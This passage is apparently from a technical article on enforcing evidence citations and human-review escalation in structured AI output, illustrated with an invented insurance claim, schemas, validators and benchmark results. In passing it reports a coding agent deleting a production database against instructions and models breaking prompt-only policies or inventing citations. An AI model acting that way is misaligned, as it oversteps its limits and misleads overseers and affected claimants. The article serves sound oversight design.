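# Evidence requirements and escalation to human review in structured AI output, and how to check that they are enforced

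## What an evidence and escalation rule looks like

Structured output is an answer that a language model gives as a record with named fields, usually in JSON format, instead of free text. Organisations use it where software has to act on the answer, because a program can read a field called "decision" more reliably than it can read a letter. An evidence requirement obliges the model to cite, in the record, the material behind its decision. An escalation rule specifies which cases go to a human reviewer. Both are useful to insurers, hospitals and benefit offices, where a wrong decision harms someone's finances or health and the person affected may later ask for the reasons.

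### One claim and its record

Take an invented home-insurance claim. A joint under a kitchen sink fails, water ruins the floor, and the householder claims 3,200 euros. Her file holds a claim form, photographs, a plumber's report and a repair estimate. The insurer uses a language model to recommend an outcome, and the model returns this:

```json
{
  "decision": "approve",
  "evidence": [
    {"source_id": "policy-4.2",
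     "quotation": "We pay for damage from a sudden escape of water."},
    {"source_id": "file-03",
     "quotation": "Joint failed under pressure; no sign of earlier leakage."}
  ],
  "contradicting_evidence": [],
  "missing_items": [],
  "question_to_claimant": null,
  "confidence": 0.93,
  "reason_for_review": null,
  "rule_version": "2026-09"
}
```

The decision field takes one of five values: approve, deny, needs_information, human_review or refuse. Each evidence item names a source and quotes it, which allows two separate checks. The first is whether the quoted words appear in the source, which a program can check by searching. The second is whether those words support the claim, which requires judgment. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which tests clinical answers tied to verbatim quotations, uses another model for the second check. That model may use only the quotation, not outside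 knowledge, and its verdict is "contradicted" if the quotation contradicts any point of the claim, even if it supports the others.

The field for contradicting evidence is needed because a model could otherwise satisfy any citation rule by quoting only one side of the file. Confidence is a number the model assigns to its own answer. An insurer can use it to send every case under some threshold to a person, though none of the four rules below does so.

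The rule version matters because insurers change their limits. *EnvOS* (2026) reports that, in simulated claim approvals, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 applied an outdated limit in nine of ten episodes when it received no further information about the policy. Claude Opus got every such claim right. A model working from the old limit can still write down the new version number, so the insurer's software should fill in the version field.

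The insurer has four rules:

1. A recommendation to approve or deny cites at least one policy clause and at least one item from the claim file.
2. If a required document is missing, the system asks for it by name.
3. A claim goes to a person if the evidence conflicts, if the sum is above 5,000 euros, or if the model recommends denial.
4. The system refuses any request outside its authority.

The record above satisfies all four, and the insurer can pay without human review.

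### Abstaining, asking, escalating and refusing

Small changes to the claim lead to quite different outcomes.

| What changes | Decision field | Outcome | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file has no repair estimate | needs_information | Information request | The claimant receives a question that names the estimate |
| The plumber reports a sudden break, a surveyor reports weeks of damp, and nobody kept the joint | human_review | Abstention, and escalation under rule 3 | A reviewer weighs the two reports |
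| The repair costs 7,400 euros | approve | Escalation under rule 3 | A reviewer confirms or overturns the approval |
| The claimant asks the system to backdate her policy | refuse | Refusal | The system declines and changes nothing |

An information request makes sense when a document that would settle the matter exists or could exist. The model abstains when it classifies the available evidence as insufficient to settle the matter. In the case of the lost joint, abstention is appropriate but an information request is not, because the file is as complete as it will ever be.

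*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a medical benchmark, builds the same distinction into its answers. AI systems audit 750 cases from hospital records and return one of four verdicts: yes, no, indeterminate for lack of data, or indeterminate because medically ambiguous. One question is whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. A "no" requires at least two readings of creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, in that window. If there is only one reading and no qualifying rise, the correct verdict is indeterminate for lack of data. For a patient on chronic dialysis, the verdict is "medically ambiguous" even if all the readings are there, because the usual thresholds do not apply.

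In 150 of the 750 cases, the reference answer was one of the two indeterminate verdicts. Three models chose the reference answers by vote, and clinicians who checked a sample agreed with 64 of 70. A system that returns "lack of data" when that is the reference answer has completed the task. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of deployment, scores a correct indeterminate verdict as a success and treats escalation as a later decision about a finished case. Its routing policy is based only on stated confidence, so a confident "lack of data" passes without review, while a hesitant "yes" goes to a clinician.

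So there are two decisions, what the evidence establishes and who handles the case. The insurer's record blurs them a little, because "human_review" names a handler but appears in a list of findings. Counting escalations by that value alone would miss the 7,400-euro claim, which goes to a person with a clear "approve" on it. In this example, "human_review" marks an abstention, while the review-reason field marks every escalation, whatever the model decided. A stricter design would use separate fields for the finding and the handler.

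Refusal does not depend on the evidence. The system has no power to backdate the householder's policy, even if her file is flawless. Asking her for more documents would be wrong because it would suggest that the right document could change the date.

### Where a rule can sit

An insurer can put a rule in the prompt, in the schema, in program code around the model, or in its office procedures. How well each place can prevent violations depends partly on the rule. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) distinguishes strict rules from fuzzy ones. It also distinguishes hard enforcement, which is deterministic, from soft enforcement, which relies on a model and carries no guarantee. Rule 3 has to be enforced in more than one place because it contains both a strict condition ("above 5,000 euros") and a fuzzy one ("the evidence conflicts").

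**The prompt** is the instruction text that the model receives with the case. It can include any written rule, but nothing ensures that the model follows it. Baracaldo calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement, citing a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing.

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured how often a model breaks rules that are given only in its prompt. A 26-billion-parameter open model acted as an airline service agent in a simulation, with the airline's policy in its prompt. Of 353 calls that would change something, such as a booking, 234 (66.3%) broke the policy, or 36.8% under a more lenient reading of the clause on customer confirmation. When program code checked each call first, 3 of the 116 calls that went through broke a clause. In a retail simulation, code checks reduced the share from 30.8% to 6.9%. The exact rates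 will not carry over to a leading model, because the model is small and the researchers were testing their own product, but a second, larger open model showed the same pattern. Prompt-only rules are still common. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that 5 of 14 policy layers in production tools depend on the model following its instructions.

**The schema** is a machine-readable description of the fields a record must have and the values they may take. Software can enforce it while the model writes by blocking any text that would break it. An insurer can thus rule out a decision of "maybe" or an empty evidence list. In its documentation, the software vendor dottxt recommends requiring one to three evidence snippets of 10 to 140 characters each, a short summary, and a confidence value used to send doubtful cases to a person. It claims that the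 required snippets force the model to ground its reasoning in the input, but the documentation includes no measurements. There is reason to doubt this claim, because a model that has found no evidence must still write at least one snippet, and checking the output against the schema cannot distinguish a real quotation from an invented one of the same length.

**Program code** can do more because it can use information from outside the record. A validator, which is ordinary code that accepts or rejects a finished record, can search the plumber's report for the quoted sentence. Routing code can read the sum from the claims system, so the model cannot misstate it, and can send every "deny" to a person regardless of what the claimant wrote in her letter. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a design in which the rules sit wholly outside the model's context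 and any error in the checking software blocks the action, and it reports that this caused friction in field tests. The best way to enforce rule 4 is to give the system no write access to policy dates, so it cannot backdate a policy.

One weakness of code, however, is that it depends on what the model wrote when conditions are fuzzy. If the model leaves the field for contradicting evidence empty, the router detects no conflict and pays the claim. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) gives reason to expect this, as it found that models acting as judges under-use verdicts such as "conflicting" even when their instructions provide for them.

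The other weakness is that a program will execute a badly written rule exactly as written. When Yu and colleagues had a model translate policies into code, the clause "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool, including the two lookups that perform the authentication. The insurer could easily make the same mistake with "take no action on an incomplete file", which would block the request for the missing estimate. *ToolGuardian* (2026) makes the general point that deterministic rules make a policy executable but don't prove that it is complete or correct.

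**The organisation's procedures** cover what happens after the software has finished. Someone with enough time and the authority to overturn the recommendation has to read the escalated claims, and the payments desk has to hold the money until that person signs. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) shows how procedures can work with the other layers. A model reviewed web pages and produced structured records, code removed or downgraded records that lacked minimum evidence, and no claim about a particular insurer could become public until a human had checked the quotation, its context and the counterargument. Procedures are the only one of the four places where a person can judge a conflict between a plumber and a surveyor, but busy staff can easily skip them unless code holds the payment.

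### Three questions for a checker

An auditor who pulls a hundred old records can check whether each is well formed, whether what it states is true, and whether the insurer followed the required procedure. A record can pass any of these checks and fail the others. If the 7,400-euro claim went straight to payment, the insurer broke rule 3 (a missed escalation), even if the record is well formed and every quotation in it is genuine. A denial with an invented quotation may still have reached the right reviewer.

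A program can settle the first question completely. The second has several parts. Citation validity is the share of cited items that exist in the material the model received, and a program can compute that too. Judging whether the cited items support the decision takes a reader. Reliance is harder still to check, because it concerns whether the evidence affected the decision or the model attached it afterwards. In the dottxt pattern, the model writes its label before its evidence, so it could have attached the evidence afterwards.

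A correct decision also does not show that the underlying rule judgements are correct. *InsClaimBench* (2026) gave six models 3,780 synthetic motor, property and health claims, with about 23 individual rules to judge per claim. The models made the right payout decision in 74% to 80% of cases, but in 48% to 67% of all cases they made the right decision and misjudged at least one rule. This is partly because each claim involves so many rules. The best model judged 95.5% of single rules correctly. If its errors were independent, it would get all 23 right in about 0.955^23, or 35%, of claims, which is close to the measured 36.9%. The benchmark also asked for rule judgements and payout decisions in separate requests, so it does not show a model reasoning from a wrong rule judgement to a right payout. It does show that an insurer cannot infer from correct payouts that the model has read the policy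 correctly.

To assess procedure, Chatrath and colleagues graded the logged steps of each clinical audit against lists of required actions and prohibited shortcuts, such as inferring a diagnosis from an administrative code alone. Across 16 systems, the share of verdicts that were both correct and free of prohibited shortcuts was 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points lower than the share that were correct. The grader was a language model that was also one of the systems under test. The benchmark uses a rule, rather than a language model, to check whether a cited record was among those retrieved.

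### What each kind of evidence can answer

Formal guarantees cover the form of the output. If the enforcement software works as specified, every record fits the schema, so there is no need to sample cases to check. Controlled experiments test for cause and effect by changing one thing and holding the rest fixed. *InsClaimBench* did this with altered facts and found that models failed to make 29% to 40% of the required changes in intermediate judgements, even where they had judged the original claim correctly. An evidence-removal test applies the same method to citations by rerunning a case without a cited item and checking whether the decision changes as it should.

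Benchmarks estimate how often a model is right on the kinds of case they contain. The *InsClaimBench* files have no missing or conflicting documents, so an insurer can learn little about rules 2 and 3 from its scores. A replay applies a different threshold to saved cases to see which ones would have gone to a person. This works because the model has already finished when the routing happens. It does not work for rule 2, because a question to the claimant changes the file and everything after it. A replay also needs a figure for how often reviewers reach the right decision, which only studies of human reviewers can supply. Chatrath and colleagues had to assume 90%. Court cases establish what an organisation owes the people it decides about, usually after something has gone wrong, but they are little help in estimating how often that happens. Somebody has to audit this insurer's records to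 find out whether it sent its 7,400-euro claims to a person last year.

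## What a schema and a validator can guarantee

The insurer's software can prevent some faults in a record, whatever the model does. The schema prevents structural faults, and a validator prevents some that can be found only by comparing the record with the claim file.

### How constrained decoding works

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the surrounding software picks one. Constrained decoding intervenes just before the pick. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, set out the usual loop, which runs roughly as follows:

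1. The software translates the schema into a grammar or an automaton, which is a set of states with rules for what text may follow in each.
2. From the text written so far, it works out which tokens could still lead to a valid record. It masks all others by setting their probability to zero.
3. It samples the next token from those that remain, adds it to the text and moves the automaton to its next state.
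4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the model produces the token that ends the output, which stays masked until the record is complete.

In symbols, let p(t) be the model's probability for token t, and let m(t) be 1 if the token is permitted and 0 if not. The software then samples from

p′(t) = m(t) · p(t) / Σₛ m(s) · p(s)

Suppose the model has reached the decision field in the kitchen-sink claim, and treat each possible value as one token. The model gives "approve" a probability of 0.5, "unclear" 0.4 and "deny" 0.1. The schema has no value "unclear", so the mask removes it, and "approve" rises to 0.5/0.6, or 83%. The record will be valid, but it won't show that the model had put 40% on "unclear". A model can abstain only if the schema has a value for it, which is a practical reason to include values such as "needs_information" and "human_review".

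Masking doesn't have to slow the model down. On a set of function-call schemas, Geng and colleagues measured a median of 15.4 milliseconds per token without constraints and 6.4 with Guidance, an open-source framework. Guidance is faster because it fills in text that the schema fully determines, such as field names, without running the model. Outlines, another framework, took 30 milliseconds per token, plus about 3.5 seconds to prepare each schema.

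### Making the required fields depend on the decision

The insurer's first rule applies only to approvals and denials, and its second only to incomplete files. The schema therefore has to require different fields for different decisions. The JSON Schema language has an if/then keyword for this, but OpenAI's *Structured outputs*, the company's developer guide, does not list it among the supported features. The alternative is to define one record type per decision and let the model's output match any of them. OpenAI supports this with the keyword anyOf, though not at the top level of a schema, so the fragment below puts the alternatives inside a field called "result":

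```json
"result": {"anyOf": [
  {"type": "object",
   "properties": {
     "policy_evidence": {"type": "array", "minItems": 1,
                         "items": {"$ref": "#/$defs/quote"}},
     "file_evidence":   {"type": "array", "minItems": 1,
                         "items": {"$ref": "#/$defs/quote"}},
     "decision": {"type": "string", "enum": ["approve", "deny"]}},
   "required": ["policy_evidence", "file_evidence", "decision"],
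   "additionalProperties": false},

  {"type": "object",
   "properties": {
     "policy_evidence": {"type": "array",
                         "items": {"$ref": "#/$defs/quote"}},
     "file_evidence":   {"type": "array",
                         "items": {"$ref": "#/$defs/quote"}},
     "decision": {"type": "string", "enum": ["needs_information"]},
     "missing_items": {"type": "array", "minItems": 1,
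                       "items": {"type": "string"}},
     "question_to_claimant": {"type": "string"}},
   "required": ["policy_evidence", "file_evidence", "decision",
                "missing_items", "question_to_claimant"],
   "additionalProperties": false}
]}
```

Here "quote" stands for an object with a source ID and a quotation. Two more record types would cover "human_review", which must include a reason, and "refuse".

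The earlier record's single evidence list is now split in two, because two policy clauses alone would satisfy a minimum length of two on a mixed list. Requiring at least one item in each list expresses the insurer's first rule exactly.

The order of the fields matters too. OpenAI generates fields in the order the schema lists them, so in this fragment the model writes its evidence before its decision. If it leaves the list of file evidence empty, the first record type is no longer possible, and the mask blocks "approve" and "deny". With the decision first, as in the dottxt pattern, a model that had written "approve" would have to supply a quotation even if it hadn't found one. Putting the evidence first doesn't prove that the model relied on it, but it prevents the model from writing the decision first and then adding citations to support it.

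### What the providers enforce

Every provider enforces only part of JSON Schema. OpenAI supports fixed lists of values, minimum and maximum list lengths, limits on numbers, and text patterns. It requires every object to forbid extra fields and list all its fields as required, so an optional field becomes a required one that may hold "null". A request with an unsupported schema produces an error, which is the safe behaviour because the developer finds out at once.

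OpenAI's support for minimum list lengths does not extend to fine-tuned models, which a customer has trained further on its own data. An insurer that fine-tuned a model on its past claims would lose the part of the schema that enforces its evidence rule.

Anthropic offered structured output as a public beta in November 2025 and made it generally available in February 2026, according to its *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025). Anthropic's developer guide, *Structured outputs*, attributes the guarantee to constrained decoding and likewise describes support for a subset of JSON Schema. Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models*, written for customers who run Claude on Google's servers, gives two of the limits: objects must forbid extra fields, and a schema cannot restrict the size of a number or the length of a text. With Claude, then, a validator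 has to check that the confidence value is between 0 and 1 and that each quotation has at least the ten characters dottxt recommends.

Anthropic's Python library transforms the developer's schema before sending it and validates the reply afterwards, while its Java library rejects unsupported constraints at the start. So an insurer should look at the schema that its library sends.

Citation features may also conflict with structured output. Anthropic has a feature that links Claude's answers to passages in the supplied documents, but an unofficial guide, *Claude API Structured Output*, reports that requesting both at once causes an error. If so, the insurer must either make two requests or ask for source IDs and quotations as ordinary fields, as the sample record does. The provider doesn't guarantee that quotations in ordinary fields are genuine.

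### How well the guarantee holds on real schemas

Documentation describes what a provider intends to enforce, while Geng and colleagues tested what constrained decoding achieves in practice. They collected 9,558 real schemas in ten sets, from short function signatures to server configurations with hundreds of fields, and tested all but the easiest and hardest sets. They compared four open-source frameworks, the OpenAI and Google services, and a model given only a prompt and two examples. For each schema, they recorded whether the framework accepted it and whether the resulting record was valid. They ran the open-source frameworks with one small model, Llama 3.2 1B, and counted anything slower than 40 seconds as a failure.

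For each framework, the table gives the percentage of schemas it accepted and the percentage it both accepted and produced a valid record for.

| Framework | Function calls | GitHub, 10–30 fields | GitHub, 100–500 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 100 / 90 | 100 / 65 | 100 / 13 |
| Guidance | 98 / 96 | 90 / 86 | 60 / 41 |
| llama.cpp | 98 / 95 | 85 / 75 | 61 / 39 |
| XGrammar | 100 / 93 | 91 / 79 | 69 / 28 |
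| Outlines | 99 / 95 | 86 / 59 | 47 / 3 |
| OpenAI | 89 / 89 | 30 / 29 | 9 / 9 |
| Google Gemini | 86 / 86 | 8 / 7 | under 1 |

The two commercial services rejected most of the harder schemas, but their output nearly always matched the ones they accepted. The open-source frameworks accepted far more schemas but failed more often. Outlines failed mainly because it ran out of time. The second percentages of the two groups are not strictly comparable because the commercial services ran their own, larger models.

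In a second test, Geng and colleagues ran the open-source frameworks on the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of feature. They looked for over-constraint, where a framework blocks records that the schema permits, and under-constraint, where it lets through records that the schema forbids. XGrammar was under-constrained at least once in 38 categories, and Guidance in one. Under-constraint is the more dangerous fault for an insurer because the framework accepts the schema and the model usually complies anyway, so nobody notices that a rule is unenforced until the model breaks it.

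These results call for some caution because the benchmark's code is in the Guidance project's repository, and Guidance came out best. The tests also date from early 2025, before Anthropic offered the feature, so the Gemini and OpenAI figures may understate what those services accept now. The insurer's schema is also much smaller than most of those in the hardest set. The insurer can easily remedy under-constraint by running every finished record through an ordinary schema checker, as the researchers did, and rejecting any that fail.

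### Truncation and refusal

Even with perfect enforcement, some requests end without a valid record. OpenAI describes three causes: the output reaches its length limit, the model refuses for safety reasons, or a content filter stops the output midway. The service flags each case in the response, outside the record. For refusals, OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* describes a separate text field, so a program can detect a refusal without interpreting prose.

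That field means something different from the value "refuse" in the insurer's record. The householder who asks for a backdated policy should receive a complete record with the decision "refuse", because the insurer's fourth rule applies. A safety refusal by the provider means that the model produced no decision. A photograph in the file may have triggered the refusal, even if the claim is valid.

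The insurer's software should therefore treat all three endings as undecided. If the response was truncated, the software can repeat the request with a higher length limit. If that fails, or if the model refused, the claim goes to a person. The software should not pay every claim whose output lacks the word "deny".

### What only a validator can check

A schema restricts only the text of the output, so a sentence falsely attributed to the plumber's report fits it as well as a real quotation.

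The insurer can narrow this gap by building a new schema for each claim. Its software can list the IDs of the documents in the file as the only permitted values of the source field, so the model can't cite a document that doesn't exist. OpenAI allows up to 1,000 listed values per schema, which is plenty for a household claim. The drawback is that a model without evidence then has to cite a real but irrelevant document, which is much harder for a program to detect than an invented ID. The method is safer if the schema also lets the model submit no evidence, as the second record type above does.

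For everything else, the insurer needs a validator with access to the file. The main checks are these:

| Check | What the program does | A wrong record that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | Looks up each ID among the documents sent with this claim | Cites a real document that has no bearing on the point |
| The quotation matches | Searches the named document for the quoted words | Quotes a genuine sentence and omits the exception in the next one |
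| The numbers match | Compares the sum with the claims system and adds up the estimate again | Gives the right total for repairs that the leak did not make necessary |
| The evidence fits the claim type | For water damage, demands a clause from the water section and a report on the cause | Cites a report on the cause that points to slow damp |
| The fields agree | Rejects an approval that also lists missing documents | Leaves both the missing and the contradicting items empty |

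A quotation search that requires identical characters will reject accurate quotations because of a line break or a scanning error, so the program should first standardize spaces, hyphens and quotation marks. It should also require a minimum quotation length, since a single word such as "water" would match most plumbers' reports. The program also has to handle different number formats, or it may read "3.200,00" in an estimate as 3.20 euros instead of 3,200. The claim type has to come from the claims system, because a model that supplied it could choose a type whose evidence rule it can meet.

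As the last column shows, a record can pass every check and still be wrong. *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (Shanivendra, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about American tax documents. All of the system's accepted answers had citations in the required format, but human reviewers found that the cited text fully supported the claim in 94.5% of cases.

### When a check fails

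When a check fails, the software can repair the record itself, return it to the model for another attempt, or pass the case on.

Repair is safe when it changes only the form, such as removing a stray space from an ID, but not when it supplies content. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) describes a tool that has a language model draft legal rules with citations. If the model cites an invalid source, the tool searches for the passage most similar to the rule and attaches that. This may be tolerable for a draft that experts will test, but in a claim decision it would give the householder a reason that played no part in the outcome.

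A second attempt often helps when the error is in the format. In Shanivendra's system, most failures were missing or badly formatted citations, and the software asked the model to write the answer again with firmer instructions. But each retry gives a bad record another chance to pass. Suppose the file contains nothing about the cause of the leak, so any evidence cited for it must be wrong, and the validator misses 5% of wrong citations. If attempts are independent, the chance that a wrong record passes is 5% after one attempt and 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, after three. The insurer should therefore allow one or two retries, tell the model which check failed, and log every attempt.

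After that, the case should go to a person. A failed check means the software could not confirm the grounds for the decision. It may even be a reason to doubt the decision, because a model is more likely to invent or distort a quotation when the file doesn't contain the one it needs. Approving a claim when the check fails would also reward anyone who can make it fail, for example by uploading a scan the search program cannot read. Denying the claim automatically would be unfair to honest claimants whose scans are poor. Review takes staff time, and an over-strict validator can send reviewers too many sound claims, but the insurer can see that in its logs and correct it.

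Shanivendra's system advises analysts and makes no payments, so it ends in abstention instead. It can abstain at two points. Before the model writes anything, the software converts the question and every passage into vectors and measures how close each passage is to the question. If the best passage scores below a fixed threshold, the system replies that the evidence is insufficient. Otherwise, the model answers from the retrieved text alone, and the software checks the citations. If several attempts fail this check, the system abstains.

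The first of these tests does not depend on the model's own assessment of its evidence. However, similarity measures whether a passage is about the same subject, not whether it answers the question. A plumber's report that describes the sink, the joint and the ruined floor but omits the cause would score high on "What caused the leak?" In the evaluation, the system abstained correctly in 88% of the cases where the documents did not contain an answer, but that figure rests on few cases because there were only 55 questions in all. For the insurer, a list of required documents is a better test of completeness than similarity, because the insurer knows in advance what a water claim needs.

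### Should the model or program code apply the routing rule?

The insurer could ask the model whether a claim needs review, or have code determine this from the record and the claims system. Code is the obvious choice for a single limit such as 5,000 euros. The choice is harder when a rule gains exceptions, as insurance rules tend to.

Suppose the insurer decides that a claim may skip review only if the sum is at most 5,000 euros (A), unless an approved repair firm wrote the estimate (B), unless that firm is under investigation (C). If a surveyor has already signed off the repair (D), the sum does not matter at all. Simpson and colleagues show how to turn a chain of this form into one logical expression. The sum condition is satisfied or waived if

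A ∨ (B ∧ ¬C) ∨ D

that is, if A holds, or B holds without C, or D holds. Code that evaluates this expression gives the same answer every time for the same facts.

Simpson and colleagues tested whether language models can apply such chains reliably. They gave models the text of a rule and the facts of a case, and compared the models' answers with those of their own rule engine on 225 scenarios. One set of 58 scenarios concerned an invented construction insurance policy. The policy never pays to fix a defective part. It pays for damage that the defect causes elsewhere, but normally not for damage done to reach the defect. For projects of at least £100 million, it also pays for that access damage unless the fault lies in the design, and for projects of at least £500 million, it pays even for design faults.

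In March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 56 of the 58 questions correctly. In April it answered all 58 and another 16 correctly, as did two of Anthropic's models. OpenAI had announced no new version in between. On a different set of 68 questions, about an invented law for spacecraft crews, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 61 correct answers to 67 over the same month, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 to 60. The Opus improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, because in March the researchers had rerun each of the seven questions it failed ten times, and it never answered any of them correctly.

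The researchers then wrote 20 harder construction cases. GPT-5.4 got all of them right with reasoning set to low, and 19 at its default setting, without extended reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 got 18 right. One of its mistakes was on a project worth £499 million, just below a threshold.

Better prompts did not easily fix the errors. On the spacecraft law, a prompt that stressed the exemptions cut wrongful rejections from seven to four but added 20 wrongful acceptances. The insurer would be worse off with that change, because its third rule sends every denial to a person but lets small approvals go straight to payment.

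These results support using code, but less strongly than the engine's perfect score suggests. Simpson and colleagues work for the company that sells the engine, and "correct" in the 225 scenarios means agreement with the rules they had written for it, so the engine was almost certain to score well. A non-lawyer wrote the insurance scenarios. The strongest models matched the engine on the main insurance set, and Anthropic has since released newer models. A separate, more independent test used 949 cases from nine published sets of legal tasks. The engine was significantly more accurate on that test than each of three leading models, though part of GPT-5.4's deficit came from the format of the prompt.

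Two limits of the engine matter more than its scores. First, in the 225 scenarios it received the facts as clean fields, such as the project's value and whether the defect was one of design. In a real claim, someone or something has to extract those facts from letters and reports, and code cannot judge whether a plumber and a surveyor contradict each other. Second, the engine guarantees only that a rule is executed correctly. As Simpson and colleagues acknowledge, someone may already have missed part of the source text or translated it wrongly. Yu and colleagues' authentication rule, which blocked the tools needed to authenticate, was such an error. A model that reads the whole file may also notice something that no rule covers, such as an estimate dated before the leak.

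The main argument for code is stability. An insurer that tested a model's routing in March could not assume in April that the results still held, but it can read its code, which stays the same until someone edits it.

The two methods can be combined so that each covers the other's weakness. Code applies every strict condition to facts from the claims system, and the model reports conflicts and anything unusual. A claim goes to a person if either flags it, and the model cannot cancel a flag set by code. A mistake by the model can therefore cause an unnecessary review, or a missed one where only the model could have detected the problem, but it cannot let a 7,400-euro claim through without review. The drawback is lower coverage, because every false alarm takes up a reviewer's time.

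### Accepting only what the system can prove

A validator checks that the cited material exists. A more ambitious design also checks the reasoning from that material to the conclusion. *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026) presents such a system for answering questions about tables. It uses Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, and Lean's kernel, the small program that checks them.

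The system translates the question into a formal statement with a gap where the answer belongs. A language model then retrieves values from the table through fixed tools, and the software logs each result and adds it to the proof as an established fact. The model cannot add facts of its own. It proposes an answer and a proof that the answer follows from the logged results, and the kernel checks every step. If the proof holds, the system labels the answer as verified. If the kernel rejects the proof, the model may revise it, but the system abstains if no proof passes within a set number of steps.

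However good or bad the model is, an answer cannot be labeled verified without a logged tool result behind it, and an accepted proof cannot contain an invalid step. An auditor can later run the kernel on the saved proof without the language model.

In the kitchen-sink claim, such a system could prove that the items in the estimate add up to 3,200 euros and that this total is below the limit, but it could prove that the leak was sudden only if someone had first written a formal rule specifying which entries in a plumber's report count as evidence of suddenness. Ren calls these bridging rules "lifts". Each source needs its own set, and the kernel accepts them without checking them.

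The system correctly answered all 120 questions in a set chosen to be unambiguous, while the same model with the same tools but no proof answered 114 correctly. This comparison favors the system, because it received a formal translation of each question prepared in advance. When a language model had to translate the questions, the system answered 84.2% correctly with Claude Sonnet and 87.5% with Claude Opus. Most of the remaining cases were abstentions, abandoned attempts or ambiguous questions, but Sonnet mistranslated four questions (3.3%) and Opus two (1.7%). The kernel can't detect these errors because it only checks the proof of the statement it receives.

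The user of such a system must therefore still trust the tools that read the table, the lifts, the translation of the question, and the table itself, as well as the kernel. Ren acknowledges that a wrong lift can certify a wrong claim, and in these experiments a pipeline of language models wrote the lifts with some human supervision. The tests also covered only single tables, which are far tidier than a claim file with photographs and letters. For an insurer, the method suits checks of arithmetic and limits, which ordinary code can already mostly handle. It offers little help with the plumber's report, and it would verify the total of a forged estimate just as it would for a genuine one.

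## Experiments on how the required format changes the answer

A schema can change a model's decision as well as the format of the record. Researchers test this by giving a model the same cases twice and changing only the answer format. The results depend on the model, the task, and whether the format allows for reasoning and an answer of "unknown".

### Valid records with wrong answers

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, gave each of three small models (0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters) 1,000 synthetic puzzles, such as counting the balls left in a box. One condition only asked for JSON in the prompt, while the other used constrained decoding to enforce a minimal schema for the answer.

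| Share of all answers | JSON requested | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Record fits the schema | 61.5% | 100% |
| Answer is correct, whatever its form | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Correct answer in a usable record | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Wrong answer in a valid record | 49.5% | 88.9% |

Enforcing the format barely changed the share of records that were both valid and correct, the only ones an automated claims system can use, but it did change the kind of failure. Without enforcement, 38.5% of the records were malformed, and software would have rejected them. With enforcement, nearly every failure was a well-formed record with a wrong answer. The insurer's software sends a claim to a person if its record stays malformed, but it could pay a claim whose record is well formed and wrong.

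In a second test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. All the entries were valid with and without enforcement, but enforcement cut the share that were correct from 91.5% to 48.0%. All 104 wrong entries under enforcement had the wrong duration, such as 180 minutes for a half-hour meeting. Because the errors were so uniform, they suggest a quirk of this model with this schema rather than a general loss of ability. One of the three models in the puzzle test became more accurate under enforcement.

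*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) reports better results with five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The models produced valid records on 11 to 14 of 14 tasks without enforcement and on all 14 with it. Content accuracy also rose, from 78% to 99% for one 3-billion-parameter model. Enforcement corrected all errors of form, such as a price written as text, but not misunderstandings of the task. One task required a web search and an email, but the smallest model called only the search function in every condition, because the schema accepted a single call. Another model made both calls but wrote only "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." in the email body. It still received full marks because the scoring checked only that each parameter was present.

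The two studies' results may differ because many of Chavan's tasks involve copying facts from the prompt, while Ray's puzzles require several steps of reasoning, and a minimal schema leaves no room for those steps. Neither study tested this explanation, and 14 tasks is a very small sample.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested larger models on a public benchmark that compares a model's function calls with the expected ones. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already wrote valid calls every time, and the schema left their accuracy unchanged at about 55%. The schema raised Qwen3-8B's share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100%, but its accuracy rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%. That gain probably came from calls that previously had the right content but an invalid format. An insurer whose model already writes valid records still benefits from the guarantee of valid output, but it shouldn't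 expect better decisions.

### Does a required format harm reasoning?

In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported that strict formats made models worse at reasoning. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) puts the loss at 10% to 30%. According to *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026), the vendor dottxt replied that the comparison was unfair. Later experiments therefore separate two possible causes: requesting a format in the prompt and enforcing it during generation.

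Studies disagree on whether asking for a format or enforcing it lowers accuracy more. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested six open models on maths, science and logic. Asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Three newer commercial models lost little or no accuracy with JSON. In Verma's tests on 200 school maths problems, asking for the format made little difference, but enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B.

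Nguyen and colleagues offer a proof that enforcement cannot hurt under certain conditions. Let P be the probability that the model gives the correct answer after some fixed reasoning, and let Zₜ be the total probability of all permitted tokens at step t of that answer. With enforcement, the probability becomes

P′ = P / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ)

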